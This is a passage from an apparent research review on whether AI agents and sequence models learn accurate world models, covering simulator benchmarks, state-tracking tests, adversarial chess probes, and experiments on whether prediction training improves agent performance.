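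Reinforcement learning improved some aspects of the predictions faster than others. The smaller model made 90% of its improvement in format within about 90 training steps, but needed about 250 to do the same for consistency with earlier replies. Factual accuracy rose only from 2.03 to 2.26 on a five-point scale and remained the lowest of the five grades.

In another experiment, the team trained the model with reinforcement learning on terminal recordings alone. Scores rose by 14.2 points for the terminal, 11.8 for web search, 11.5 for programming tools and 5.0 for other software tools. The team concludes that the model gained general knowledge of how environments respond. That may be partly right, but the gains in the other environments appeared within the first ten training steps. In that time, the model could have learned what kind of answer the judge scores highly, which would raise its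 scores in every environment.

### What the scores say about an ordinary agent

Qwen-AgentWorld's scores are for a learned simulator. They show that a language model can acquire a good deal of predictive information about software from recordings, but an agent without this training may contain much less.

The scores for GPT-5.4 and the Claude models are more relevant because people use these same models as agents. But in the test, a prompt instructs the model to act as a terminal, for example, and provides rules for how terminals behave, the possible commands and some sample exchanges. The model can then spend all its reasoning on a single reply. An agent doing a task may never make such a prediction, so a high score shows only that the model can predict outcomes when prompted to. A low score can also be misleading, because an agent that only needs to know whether a command will fail doesn't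 have to predict the exact error message.

In a measurement closer to ordinary behaviour, the Qwen team had an internal version of the 35-billion-parameter model work as an agent on terminal tasks, and searched its written reasoning for predictions it had made without being asked. They compared each prediction with what the terminal returned. They found that 69.9% of these predictions were correct in meaning before the model was trained as a simulator, and 78.3% were afterwards.

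In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a server running Postfix, a program that delivers email. Postfix rejected a message because it did not recognise the recipient. Before the training, the model predicted that a new routing rule would be enough to fix this, because it assumed that Postfix chooses a route before it checks the recipient. The trained model correctly predicted that Postfix would check the recipient first, so the message would never reach the routing rule.

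These percentages cover only the steps where the agent stated a prediction. It may predict mainly when the outcome is easy to foresee, or mainly when it is in doubt, so 69.9% is not its accuracy over all its actions. The training may also have changed how often it predicts and what it predicts. Even so, the result shows that an agent can make specific, mostly correct predictions during its normal work.

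### Errors of perception and errors of prediction

An agent that works from images can make a bad prediction because it misreads the scene or because it doesn't know what will happen next. Gao, Pi and colleagues tested perception and prediction separately in 15 models that accept images and text (*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, 2025). They used scenes from six simulators, covering falling and colliding objects, robot arms, indoor navigation and driving.

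Perception questions covered properties such as colour, size, position and motion. For prediction questions, a model saw the current scene, received a description of an action or physical event, and had to choose the correct next state from several options. The researchers produced the wrong options by simulating a different action or a different starting scene. These looked very similar to the right one, so a model could not succeed just by picking a realistic image.

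Qwen2-VL had the best average in the main comparison, with 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. Its accuracy often depended on the simulator, and it correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time in one simulator but 59.2% in another. Predicting the result of several actions in a row was harder still. The best model in the main comparison got 43.8% of multi-step navigation questions right, compared with 90% for people. On predicting what happens when several objects collide, the best model scored 40.2% and people scored 84%.

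To find out how much of this was due to misreading the scene, Gao and colleagues looked only at cases where the models had answered all the relevant perception questions correctly. If perception were the main problem, predictions should have been much better in these cases. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points for falling objects and 1.7 for sliding ones, and fell by 1.1 for collisions. Accuracy for the other three models in this analysis changed by about four points at most.

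This suggests that the models lacked knowledge of how objects behave, although the selection was imperfect. The perception questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers would have been guesses. The questions also may not have covered everything that determines a collision, such as the exact angle at which two objects meet. The models were generally poor at perceiving motion, and were close to chance at identifying an object's path. Irrelevant features also affected their answers. For example, they tended to judge blue objects to be faster than green ones.

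The researchers also tested stronger models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 examples per task. These models matched people on simple judgements such as comparing sizes. In the driving simulator, they correctly predicted the result of a manoeuvre 81–85% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-4o and 98% for people. On collisions and sliding objects in another simulator, scores rose from 47–60% to 60–79%. The newer models improved much less at combining views of a scene from different positions, where none scored above 70%.

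### Changes that are hard to foresee

Models do best when the result follows from information they already have. In one terminal recording, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model read a short file and several steps later had to predict the output of a command that counts the file's bytes. It counted the characters one by one, including line breaks, and correctly predicted 53. Other results follow from the code but are too laborious to work out by reasoning. When a program generated numbers from a fixed random seed, the model treated them as something it could not calculate and predicted only the format of the output.

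Frontier models are now fairly good at predicting simple failures. In the program-checked tests, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted 88.7% of terminal errors, such as those caused by a missing file, but only 53.7% of terminal replies that depended on changes made earlier in the session. On the same kind of question about software tools, it scored 88%, even though the average record was more than four times as long, so record length alone doesn't explain the lower terminal score. A more likely reason is that terminal commands change more things, and the model has to work out many of those changes instead of reading them in an earlier reply.

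Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the information needed for a prediction. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that real software can have a state too large to fit in the prompt. Someone then has to select part of it in advance, and may leave out the one file that determines the result. Web search is an extreme case, because the next reply depends on constantly changing pages across the internet. No model in the Qwen team's comparison scored above 38 on web search.

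Other agents are also difficult to predict. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) tested whether agents working together could foresee their partners' actions. Under a lenient rule, an agent got credit for naming what its partner was already doing. Accuracy fell by about a third when only the partner's next action counted. An 8-billion-parameter model could recognise its partner's current action but not predict the next one. Gemini predicted best when it had information about the objects in the environment but not about its partner's state. The researchers suggest that an agent may base its prediction on what it would do next itself, which would work only as long as the two behave alike.

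Late-2026 models can still be much worse at forecasting a change than at recognising one that has happened. *RAP* (2026) asked four models, including GPT-6-sol, about trends in research attention. GPT-6-sol had a Brier score of 0.187 for past changes and 0.261 for future ones. Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, slightly better than its forecasts. Its calibration was about equally good in both cases, but it scored worse on future changes because its probabilities were almost unrelated to which changes then occurred. These questions are harder than predicting the result of a command, because the outcome depends on the choices of thousands of researchers and not on anything the model does.

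## Can accurate predictions hide a faulty world model?

When most states of an environment allow the same next steps, a program can name a legal next step almost every time without any information about the current state. Testing one prediction at a time therefore rarely shows whether the program has that information. Researchers look for missing information by testing longer continuations, unusual situations and new tasks.

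### A predictor that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with the long version of Connect-4 described earlier. A column is a legal move unless it is full, so the state is just the heights of the columns. A program that gives all seven columns the same probability almost always makes a legal move.

A column that can hold 1,000 discs has 1,001 possible heights, from 0 to 1,000, and it is full at only one of them. With seven columns, no column is full in (1,000/1,001)^7, or 99.3%, of states. In all those states the program cannot make an illegal move, even though it ignores the game so far.

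Testing longer sequences of moves can reveal the faulty world model. Suppose the first column holds 996 discs on one board and 990 on another, and the other columns are half full. All seven moves are legal on both boards, but dropping five more discs into the first column is legal only on the second. The program gives that sequence the same probability on both. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two different states in a world like this, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of one move at a time can miss the difference.

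### Same state, different states

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this theorem. The *compression* test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after histories that lead to the same state. In the earlier example, where each turn of a key flips the chest's lock, anything that can follow one turn can also follow three. The *distinction* test checks whether the network separates histories that lead to different states. The chest's lid, for example, can open after one turn but not after two.

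In both tests, a network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. For two different states q₁ and q₂, the researchers list the shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after a history leading to q₁ but rejects after one leading to q₂. Precision is the share of all continuations the network accepts and rejects in this way that are in fact legal from q₁ but not from q₂.

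The compression test samples 30 continuations from the network after one history and checks whether the network also accepts them after another history that leads to the same state. The pair of histories scores 0 if the network rejects any continuation, and 1 otherwise.

The Connect-4 program treats all histories alike, so its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is 0. A network whose predictions depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of two moves when either order leads to the same board, would have a lower compression score.

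### Directions for Manhattan taxis

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that give driving directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks had no map, and each training example listed only the start, the destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". One network trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes through streets with randomly altered lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

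All three networks usually gave valid routes between pairs of points that were not in their training data, and the first found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers then introduced detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
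|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe reads the correct intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
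| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

(The figures for legal turns are rounded. No network was perfect.)

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 steps. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of trips would include at least one. Since 31% of trips failed, a single detour was probably enough to make a trip fail in most cases.

Training on random walks prepared a network for detours much better, probably because random walks include inefficient turns and odd approaches to a destination, so the network has already seen situations like those that follow a detour. The amount of data is a less likely explanation, since the traffic network trained on about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network and coped slightly worse with detours.

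Some of the low scores exaggerate the problem. A network that has learned to give shortest routes should assign little probability to a legal turn away from the destination, so its poor distinction recall partly reflects what it learned to do. The compression test is also very strict. If a network had an independent 2.3% chance of treating each continuation inconsistently, half of all pairs would still fail at least one of 30 checks. The random-walk network's score of 0.50 could therefore describe a fairly good model with scattered faults. The detour results are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on the 1% threshold and directly measure whether the network can finish a trip.

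Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes, using an algorithm that added false streets only when the real ones could not explain a route. The map contained streets with impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers. About 20% of the routes were invalid, because the researchers had chosen the start and end points differently from those in training. When they instead took correct routes and added random errors to 20% of them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not fully explain the network's false map.

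Language models of the time had similar gaps. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it judged further clues the same way for both sets in only 21% of cases.

### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

A random detour may miss a network's weak points. Balogh and Jelasity search for them with an adversary that plays chess as White against a network trained on lists of moves. The adversary makes only legal moves, and it succeeds if the network replies with an illegal move or ends the game before it is over.

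The strongest version looks one reply ahead. For each legal move, it finds the illegal reply to which the network gives the highest probability, and it plays the move for which that probability is greatest:

a* = argmax over legal a of [ max over illegal a' of M(a' | s, a) ].

Here s is the game so far and M is the probability the network assigns.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training recipes. The standard recipe trains a network to predict the next move in a recorded game. Another trains it to spread its probability evenly over all the legal moves. The other two recipes match these two but also train the network to make the board readable by a linear probe. The table shows how often the strongest adversary succeeded when a program sampled the network's moves from its most likely options.

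| Training games | Next move | Next move, with board | All legal moves | All legal moves, with board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 99.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 2 million random | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 95.8% | 95.9% | 97.4% | 95.9% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million by a chess engine | 78.7% | 81.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
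| 16 million by people online | 65.4% | 61.6% | 97.9% | 97.7% |

None of the networks was sound, but this was hard to detect in ordinary games. The network trained in the standard way on 10 million random games chose a legal move 99.86% of the time in new games. If its errors were independent, a game with 48 replies would contain an illegal one about 6% or 7% of the time. But when the program always took the network's most likely move, the adversary succeeded in 97% of games. About half of those successes were false endings, which break the rules but are weaker evidence that the network tracked the board incorrectly.

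The network trained by the standard recipe on people's games did better, failing in just under 40% of games with its most likely move. But those games each began with ten moves from the training data. When the researchers began with 20 random legal moves instead, the failure rate rose to 67%, and with 60 random moves it reached 86%. The network had mostly learned to handle positions that arise in sensible play.

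The "all legal moves" recipe looks worse in the table, but many of these networks failed only after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. When trained on 10 million random games, networks using this recipe lasted an average of 81 moves against the strongest adversary, compared with 52 for the standard recipe. They may have learned the rules better but been unable to apply them in very long games. A network that tracked the board regardless of the game's length would not have this problem.

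### Readable boards that may have no effect

Balogh and Jelasity also tried an adversary that plays whichever move makes the board probe most wrong. If the network chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, this should have caused many illegal replies. The adversary made the probe less accurate, but against the standard network trained on 10 million random games it caused an illegal reply 54% of the time, less often than an adversary that played random legal moves (67%).

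Other measurements fit this result. In the standard network trained on people's games, only 19% of the illegal replies this adversary caused would have been legal on the board the probe read. So the probe usually had enough of the board right to rule out the network's move. In the last layer, the change in activations that would improve the probe's reading was also nearly at right angles to the change that would improve the next-move prediction. Training a network to make its board readable raised the probe's accuracy from 96% to almost 100% for 10 million random games, but the network was no sounder.

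These results led Balogh and Jelasity to conclude that the boards they extracted have no causal role in most of the networks. In Othello, by contrast, editing the board inside the network changed its predictions as the rules required. The two findings may be compatible. The chess probes read only the last layer, where a network has already done most of the computation for choosing a move, and the researchers did not edit any activations. The chess results are good evidence about the last layer, but a network could use the board in an earlier layer and still carry an unused copy in the last.

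Training data may explain another part of the difference. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on two Othello networks from the original study by Li, Hopkins and colleagues. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When each move had a 10% chance of a random detour, the network trained on random games still played a legal game 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship network.

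The probing experiments described earlier mostly used networks trained on random games, so their positive results agree with the detour results. But in chess, training on random games was not enough to make a network sound, and random moves were much less effective at eliciting illegal replies than moves chosen for that purpose. The detour results alone therefore don't establish that the Othello network is sound.

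### From orbits to forces

Some faults appear only when people use a network for a new purpose. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to give the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to

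m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its answers for the remaining points were poor.

They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance. The task was possible, because a simple predictor led to the correct law, although it had the great advantage of receiving the true masses, positions and velocities.

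Vafa and colleagues also devised a general version of this test. They give each state an arbitrary label, train the network further on 100 labelled histories, and see how it labels new ones. They repeat this with many sets of labels. A network that relies on the state should give histories the same label if they lead to the same state, and often different labels if they lead to different states. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the same board and 0.62 for different boards, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network with the same architecture but no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

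When the researchers trained Othello networks to draw the whole board, the networks often drew a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They had kept enough information about the board to predict which moves could come next, and tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. The Connect-4 example would lead us to expect this from training on single moves.

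However, the networks in this study chose a legal Othello move only about 90% of the time, while the network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on random games almost never made an illegal one. The less accurate networks may have learned less about the board before the further training. A network trained further on only 100 examples can also come to rely on features other than the board, so a low score doesn't show that the board is absent from the activations.

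The way the orbit network represented positions also put it at a disadvantage. Its designers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own code, which was random at the start of training, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that it had learned only a rough map of space, which would make it hard to calculate distances accurately.

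They trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise to make the networks more robust, and varied how many past positions each one received. With two positions, a linear probe could read the force almost exactly (R² of 0.999), but the dimensions of the elliptical orbit less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the probe could read the orbit's dimensions almost exactly, but the force less well.

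The networks with longer histories also predicted better. By the researchers' standard, then, the more accurate predictor had the less fundamental model, the one closer to Kepler's geometry than to Newton's law. But reading the force from a network that receives two positions is less impressive than it sounds. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

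Acceleration is force divided by mass, so it is nearly a weighted sum of the two inputs and the correct output. It would therefore almost certainly be readable from any accurate network.

An ellipse is not a faulty model of these planets either, since each follows one indefinitely. The model would fail if something new, such as a passing star, acted on the planet. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would make better predictions after such changes, but they did not test this.

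### Exploring first, then answering questions

The orbit study needed further training to find out what a network could do with what it had learned. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a test for any agent, including a person. The agent first explores an environment without any reward, and can restart it at will. It then faces a new task in a modified version of that environment, knowing the type of task in advance but not the details. The tester scores only the agent's behaviour.

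AutumnBench, their first set of such tests, contains 43 small grid worlds. Some resemble arcade or board games, and others imitate processes such as plant growth. Each comes with three tasks:

- The agent watches a recording with parts of the grid hidden and picks the correct final contents from six options.
- It acts in a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, and has to identify when the change occurred.
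- It has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without being able to restart.

A memorised policy would help little, because the agent receives no reward during the exploration phase. Performance on the planning task also depends on how well the agent plans, so the hidden-grid task tests prediction more directly.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. People outscored the models in every environment and on every type of task. The comparison favoured people, because each problem's human score was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. Current models are also much stronger than those tested.

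The exploration records suggest a reason for the gap. People often restarted the world and repeated similar actions, which is a good way to test whether their actions had caused a result. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 environments. The models also tended to keep the rules they had inferred during exploration, even when they recognised that later observations contradicted those rules. A low score may therefore come from poor experiments or a failure to revise a belief, rather than an inability to represent the environment.

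### When part of a model is enough

These tests compare an agent with the full rules of its environment, but few agents need all of them. A taxi driver doesn't need to know the direction of every street in Manhattan. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that a model only has to be accurate where it matters to the agent's tasks. They prove that agents able to carry out a set of basic instructions across many tasks must have a partial model that covers the relevant states and actions.

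Their central term is "affordance", meaning an action that can achieve its purpose in a given state. A robot whose hand is beside a block can pick it up, but the same movement from across the room grasps only air. Formally, an action o is an affordance in state s if

d( P_intended(τ | s, o), P_true(τ | s, o) ) ≤ ζ,

where τ is the course of events after the action, d measures the distance between the two distributions, and ζ is the permitted error. The robot can then limit its predictions to affordances and ignore the many actions that would achieve nothing. In simulated tasks with blocks on a table, planning with a partial model of this kind earned more reward than planning with a full one, because a language model asked to predict everything made more errors and left more options to search.

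This reply is convincing as long as the agent can tell where its model stops working. In a block-stacking test, Khetarpal and colleagues gave a planner a perfect simulator but an inaccurate list of affordances. When its search was limited, the planner failed badly because the list steered it away from the actions it needed.

The shortest-route taxi network's partial model was adequate for undisturbed trips. After a detour, the network could not signal that it was lost, because its only possible outputs were another direction or an end-of-trip marker. In the restricted models that Baltieri and colleagues describe, an unfamiliar action produces a failure symbol, which at least warns the user. Whether a partial model is good enough therefore depends on how often the agent will face situations the model doesn't cover, and on what the agent does then. A fault that appears after 60 random moves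 is harmless in a chess network that only continues ordinary games, but it would matter a great deal if an opponent could look for it.

### How far the tests extend to random environments

Vafa and colleagues defined compression and distinction for worlds without randomness. They suspect the tests would also work in other settings, but leave this to later work. Comparing legal continuations would not help much with the unreliable latch, because a click and silence are both always possible.

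A tester can compare probabilities instead. The order of a click and a silence doesn't affect what the agent should believe about the lock, so its forecast of another click should be the same after either order. The tester can check this by comparing the two forecasts, without waiting for an outcome or knowing the true probability. In the distinction test, the forecast should rise from 0.68 after one click to about 0.76 after two. Such differences can be small, so the tester has to decide in advance how closely forecasts must agree to count as the same. The Connect-4-style agent, which always forecasts 0.5, would again pass on compression and fail on distinction.

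An adversary is harder to build for a random environment, because it can choose the commands but not their results. It could look for histories after which the agent's forecast is furthest from the true probabilities. This requires knowing those probabilities. A tester can calculate them for the latch, but would have to estimate them from repeated runs in a more complicated game.

In AutumnBench, 17 of the 43 worlds include random events, but Warrier and colleagues designed the scoring so that chance does not affect the right answer. In the hidden-grid task, exactly one option matches the final grid however the random events turn out. In the task with a changed rule, the change counts from the first observation that would have been impossible under the old rules. This task therefore tests whether an agent has learned what can happen, but not how often. It could not include a fall from 70%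 to 40% in the share of chests containing a coin, because no single observation would be impossible under the old rules.

The five language models scored higher in the random worlds than in the others, while people did about equally well in both. The random worlds may simply be easier, because the programs behind them generally have fewer rules for responding to events. The higher scores are therefore not good evidence that the models handle chance well.

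The compression test is also difficult to apply when a language model writes the environment. If the game's state is the whole text so far, two different histories never lead to the same state. The test then needs either an environment that stores its state separately or a tester who decides which differences in the text should not affect what follows.

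## Do agents act better when they predict better?

Many researchers expect agents that predict better to act better. *Qwen-AgentWorld* argues that an agent that can predict how its environment will respond before it acts should do no worse than one that can't. This holds for an agent that plans perfectly and predicts without using any time or compute, since it would ignore any prediction that didn't help.

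Even for that agent, a better prediction helps only if it changes a choice, so the value of accuracy depends on the decisions the agent faces. Suppose 70% of chests hold a coin and opening one costs half a coin. Agents that forecast 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 all open the chest and do equally well. The differences between their forecasts matter only at a price where they would choose differently, as in the earlier example of an overconfident agent that paid too much.

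### Training with true, mismatched and random rewards

Che and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to predict observations in the game ALFWorld, and then had it play. The training used recorded moves, so the model never practised choosing actions. It wrote eight predictions for each move, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to write predictions like those that earned a reward.

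The researchers trained three copies of the model that differed only in how they earned rewards. The first earned a reward when its prediction resembled the true next observation, the second when its prediction resembled a real observation from a different move, and the third by coin flip. The second copy is the most useful control because its training gives it the same practice as the first at reading a history and writing a prediction, but doesn't teach it what an action does.

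The table gives the results when the game listed the available actions at each step.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in a single attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Steps spent repeating a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 3.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 2.1% |
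| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 1.9% |

Training on mismatched observations made the predictions much worse but still produced 89% of the gain in single-attempt success that true observations did. Coin flips produced 73%. True observations had a small advantage in single attempts, which disappeared by eight attempts. Their 2.7-point advantage over mismatched observations may be noise, since earlier work with the same training method reported a spread of 2.1 points across three runs.

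Without the list, the agent has to compose its own commands, and the order reversed. The copy trained on true observations predicted most accurately but performed worst. It succeeded in 9.0% of single attempts, compared with 14.5% for the copy trained on mismatched observations and 14.3% for the one trained on coin flips. Over 64 attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks, while the others solved 70.8% and 74.1%, respectively.

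ScienceWorld (also called SciWorld), a science game, was much harder for this model. Training on true observations raised its prediction accuracy from 36.7% to 71.7%, while training on mismatched ones lowered it to 10.1%. Single-attempt success was below 2% in every case. With 64 attempts at each of 200 tasks, the untrained model solved 19 tasks, the copy trained on true observations solved 23, the copy trained on mismatched observations solved 29, and the copy trained on coin flips solved 32. These numbers are too small to rank the three training methods, but they are no evidence that the large gain in accuracy helped.

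All three kinds of training changed how the model acted. With the list, the untrained model carried out no action on 63% of its steps, often because its command was invalid. Training cut this to 14–20%, which could explain much of the improvement. The trained copies also got stuck in loops less often and considered alternative actions more. At 710 fixed decision points, their final choices after reasoning were more like one another's than like the untrained model's. In one game, the copy trained on mismatched observations predicted that the microwave would not heat an apple, used the microwave anyway, and completed the task.

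The researchers measured predictions with the same prompt they had used in training, so the second copy may have learned only to answer that prompt wrongly. It may still have had correct information about what actions do, and used it when playing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where the training gains came from than about whether agents need accurate predictions.

Random rewards also had inconsistent effects. When the researchers shuffled the true-observation scores among the eight predictions for each move, the share of tasks solved over 64 attempts fell from 83.9% to 71.5%. When coin flips determined the rewards, the share was 87.2%, even though coin flips, like shuffled scores, don't depend on which prediction is better. How the rewards are distributed, or chance differences between training runs, can apparently matter more than whether the rewards are correct.

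Che and colleagues also tried having a copy of the model that could see the next observation guide the predictions word by word. The model again predicted better when the copy saw true observations rather than mismatched ones (59.1% against 43.8%), and its single-attempt success was slightly higher (29.3% against 26.7%). The pattern is therefore not specific to reinforcement learning.

### Is the effect peculiar to Qwen models?

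All of these experiments used Qwen2.5 models, which is a concern because Qwen models have responded unusually well to random rewards in mathematics. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 problem set by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

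One explanation is memorisation. When given the first 60% of a problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) gives a similar explanation for Qwen3-8B, which improved even when researchers rewarded wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports that the instruction-tuned version of the Qwen maths model gained very little, and Che and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model. Memorisation seems less likely to explain the ALFWorld gains, because an agent can't complete a household task by reciting an answer. However, the model may have seen transcripts of the game.

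Random rewards might also work by changing how varied a model's answers are. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares this to training a model to be more confident, which can improve its reasoning without any feedback on its answers.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family, on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. They trained two versions of OLMo 2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version was saved at the end of general pretraining and the other shortly into the next stage, which used more specialised data. When the later version had written the answers, its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the earlier version.

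The prompt mattered too. When the researchers replaced the problems with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Mao and colleagues report the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Random rewards can affect models other than Qwen, but the effect depends on the model's earlier training and varies widely between runs. Che and colleagues give only one result for each kind of training, so their coin-flip figures are uncertain. Their comparison of true and mismatched observations also needs repeating with another model family.

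### Gains from learning to predict

*Qwen-AgentWorld* makes the best case for prediction training. The Qwen team used reinforcement learning to improve a 35-billion-parameter agent's predictions of single replies, then tested the agent on seven sets of tasks with no further training. It improved on all seven. Its success on terminal tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and the share of software problems it fixed rose from 64.5% to 67.9% on one benchmark and from 42.2% to 47.4% on another. Scores rose by 9 to 11 points on three sets of tasks of a kind the prediction training had not covered.

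The team attribute these gains to the agent predicting before it acts, and the predictions in its reasoning became more accurate. In the Postfix example, a correct prediction led directly to the right repair. But the team did not train a copy on mismatched observations or random rewards for comparison. Given Che and colleagues' results, we can't assume that gains from prediction training come from what the agent learned about its environment.

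An accurate world model may matter more when a task depends on the exact state. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Rubik's cubes by Gupta and colleagues, in which training networks on the cube's true state made that state easier to read from them with a probe. The networks in which the state was easier to read gained more from later reinforcement learning.

### Letting the agent choose what to learn

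The next observation is often a poor guide to what an agent needs to know. For example, an agent looking for an apple may easily predict the observation "You open the drawer", but this may not help it find the apple. Cai, Yang and colleagues (*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, 2026) had the agent list three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could affect its next action. They then searched other recorded games for relevant moves, and a larger language model used these moves to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. They trained the agent on the corrections and answers.

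The researchers compared this with training on next observations and with no prediction training. All the agents then imitated 32 successful games and received the same reinforcement learning on the task. The table shows success rates for the smaller of the two models, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Earlier training | ALFWorld, after imitation | ALFWorld, after reinforcement learning | WebShop, after imitation | WebShop, after reinforcement learning |
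|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 74.0% | 4.2% | 59.4% |
| Next observations | 3.1% | 76.8% | 2.1% | 67.2% |
| Answers to the agent's questions | 24.7% | 83.1% | 10.7% | 73.4% |

Before reinforcement learning, agents trained on next observations did worse than agents with no prediction training. Training on answers to the agent's own questions helped at every stage, and it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's final ALFWorld result from 84.6% to 90.1%.

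Some of this advantage may have come from the larger model that wrote the answers. In ALFWorld, the next-observation agents trained on the game's raw text, without that model's help. A useful control would train an agent on answers to questions it had asked in unrelated situations. If that agent did equally well, the choice of questions would not explain the advantage.

### Using predictions at the moment of choice

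Accuracy should matter most when an agent has to commit to a plan before it gets any real replies from its environment. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* deals with environments, such as a company's live files, that may be impossible to copy and in which trying out an action could delete something. The agent writes several complete plans, using predicted replies in place of real ones, and carries out only the plan it rates best. To make a prediction, the system can look things up in the real environment without changing it, and it can run small programs, for example to work out exactly what a document would contain after an edit.

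The researchers compared this system with two other sources of predictions: a language model that predicted each reply in a single pass, and Qwen-AgentWorld-35B. The table shows real success rates when the agent was Qwen3.5-35B.

| Source of predictions | Retail service, 1 plan | Retail service, best of 16 | Hardest app tasks, best of 16 | Office tasks with three apps, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
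| Single-pass prediction | 7.0% | 14.0% | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 36.8% | 62.3% | 13.2% | 33.0% |
| Read-only lookups | 63.2% | 79.8% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The agent has only one plan and so no alternatives to choose between, which means the rise from 7.0% to 63.2% must come from writing that plan with better replies. This is strong evidence that accurate predictions help when an agent has to rely on them. But the lookups also supplied facts about the environment, so they did more than improve predictions of what each action would do. An agent that gets a real reply after every action has less need for either the predictions or the facts.

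Agents don't necessarily benefit from good predictions when using them is optional. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues let nine models test actions in an exact copy of the environment. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose by only one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

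GPT-5 used the copy to test actions in 21% of tasks. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Qian and colleagues found that models often kept testing without making progress, or tested only the action they were already likely to choose and treated a plausible result as confirmation. Requiring a test before every action lowered the average success rate on all four tasks.

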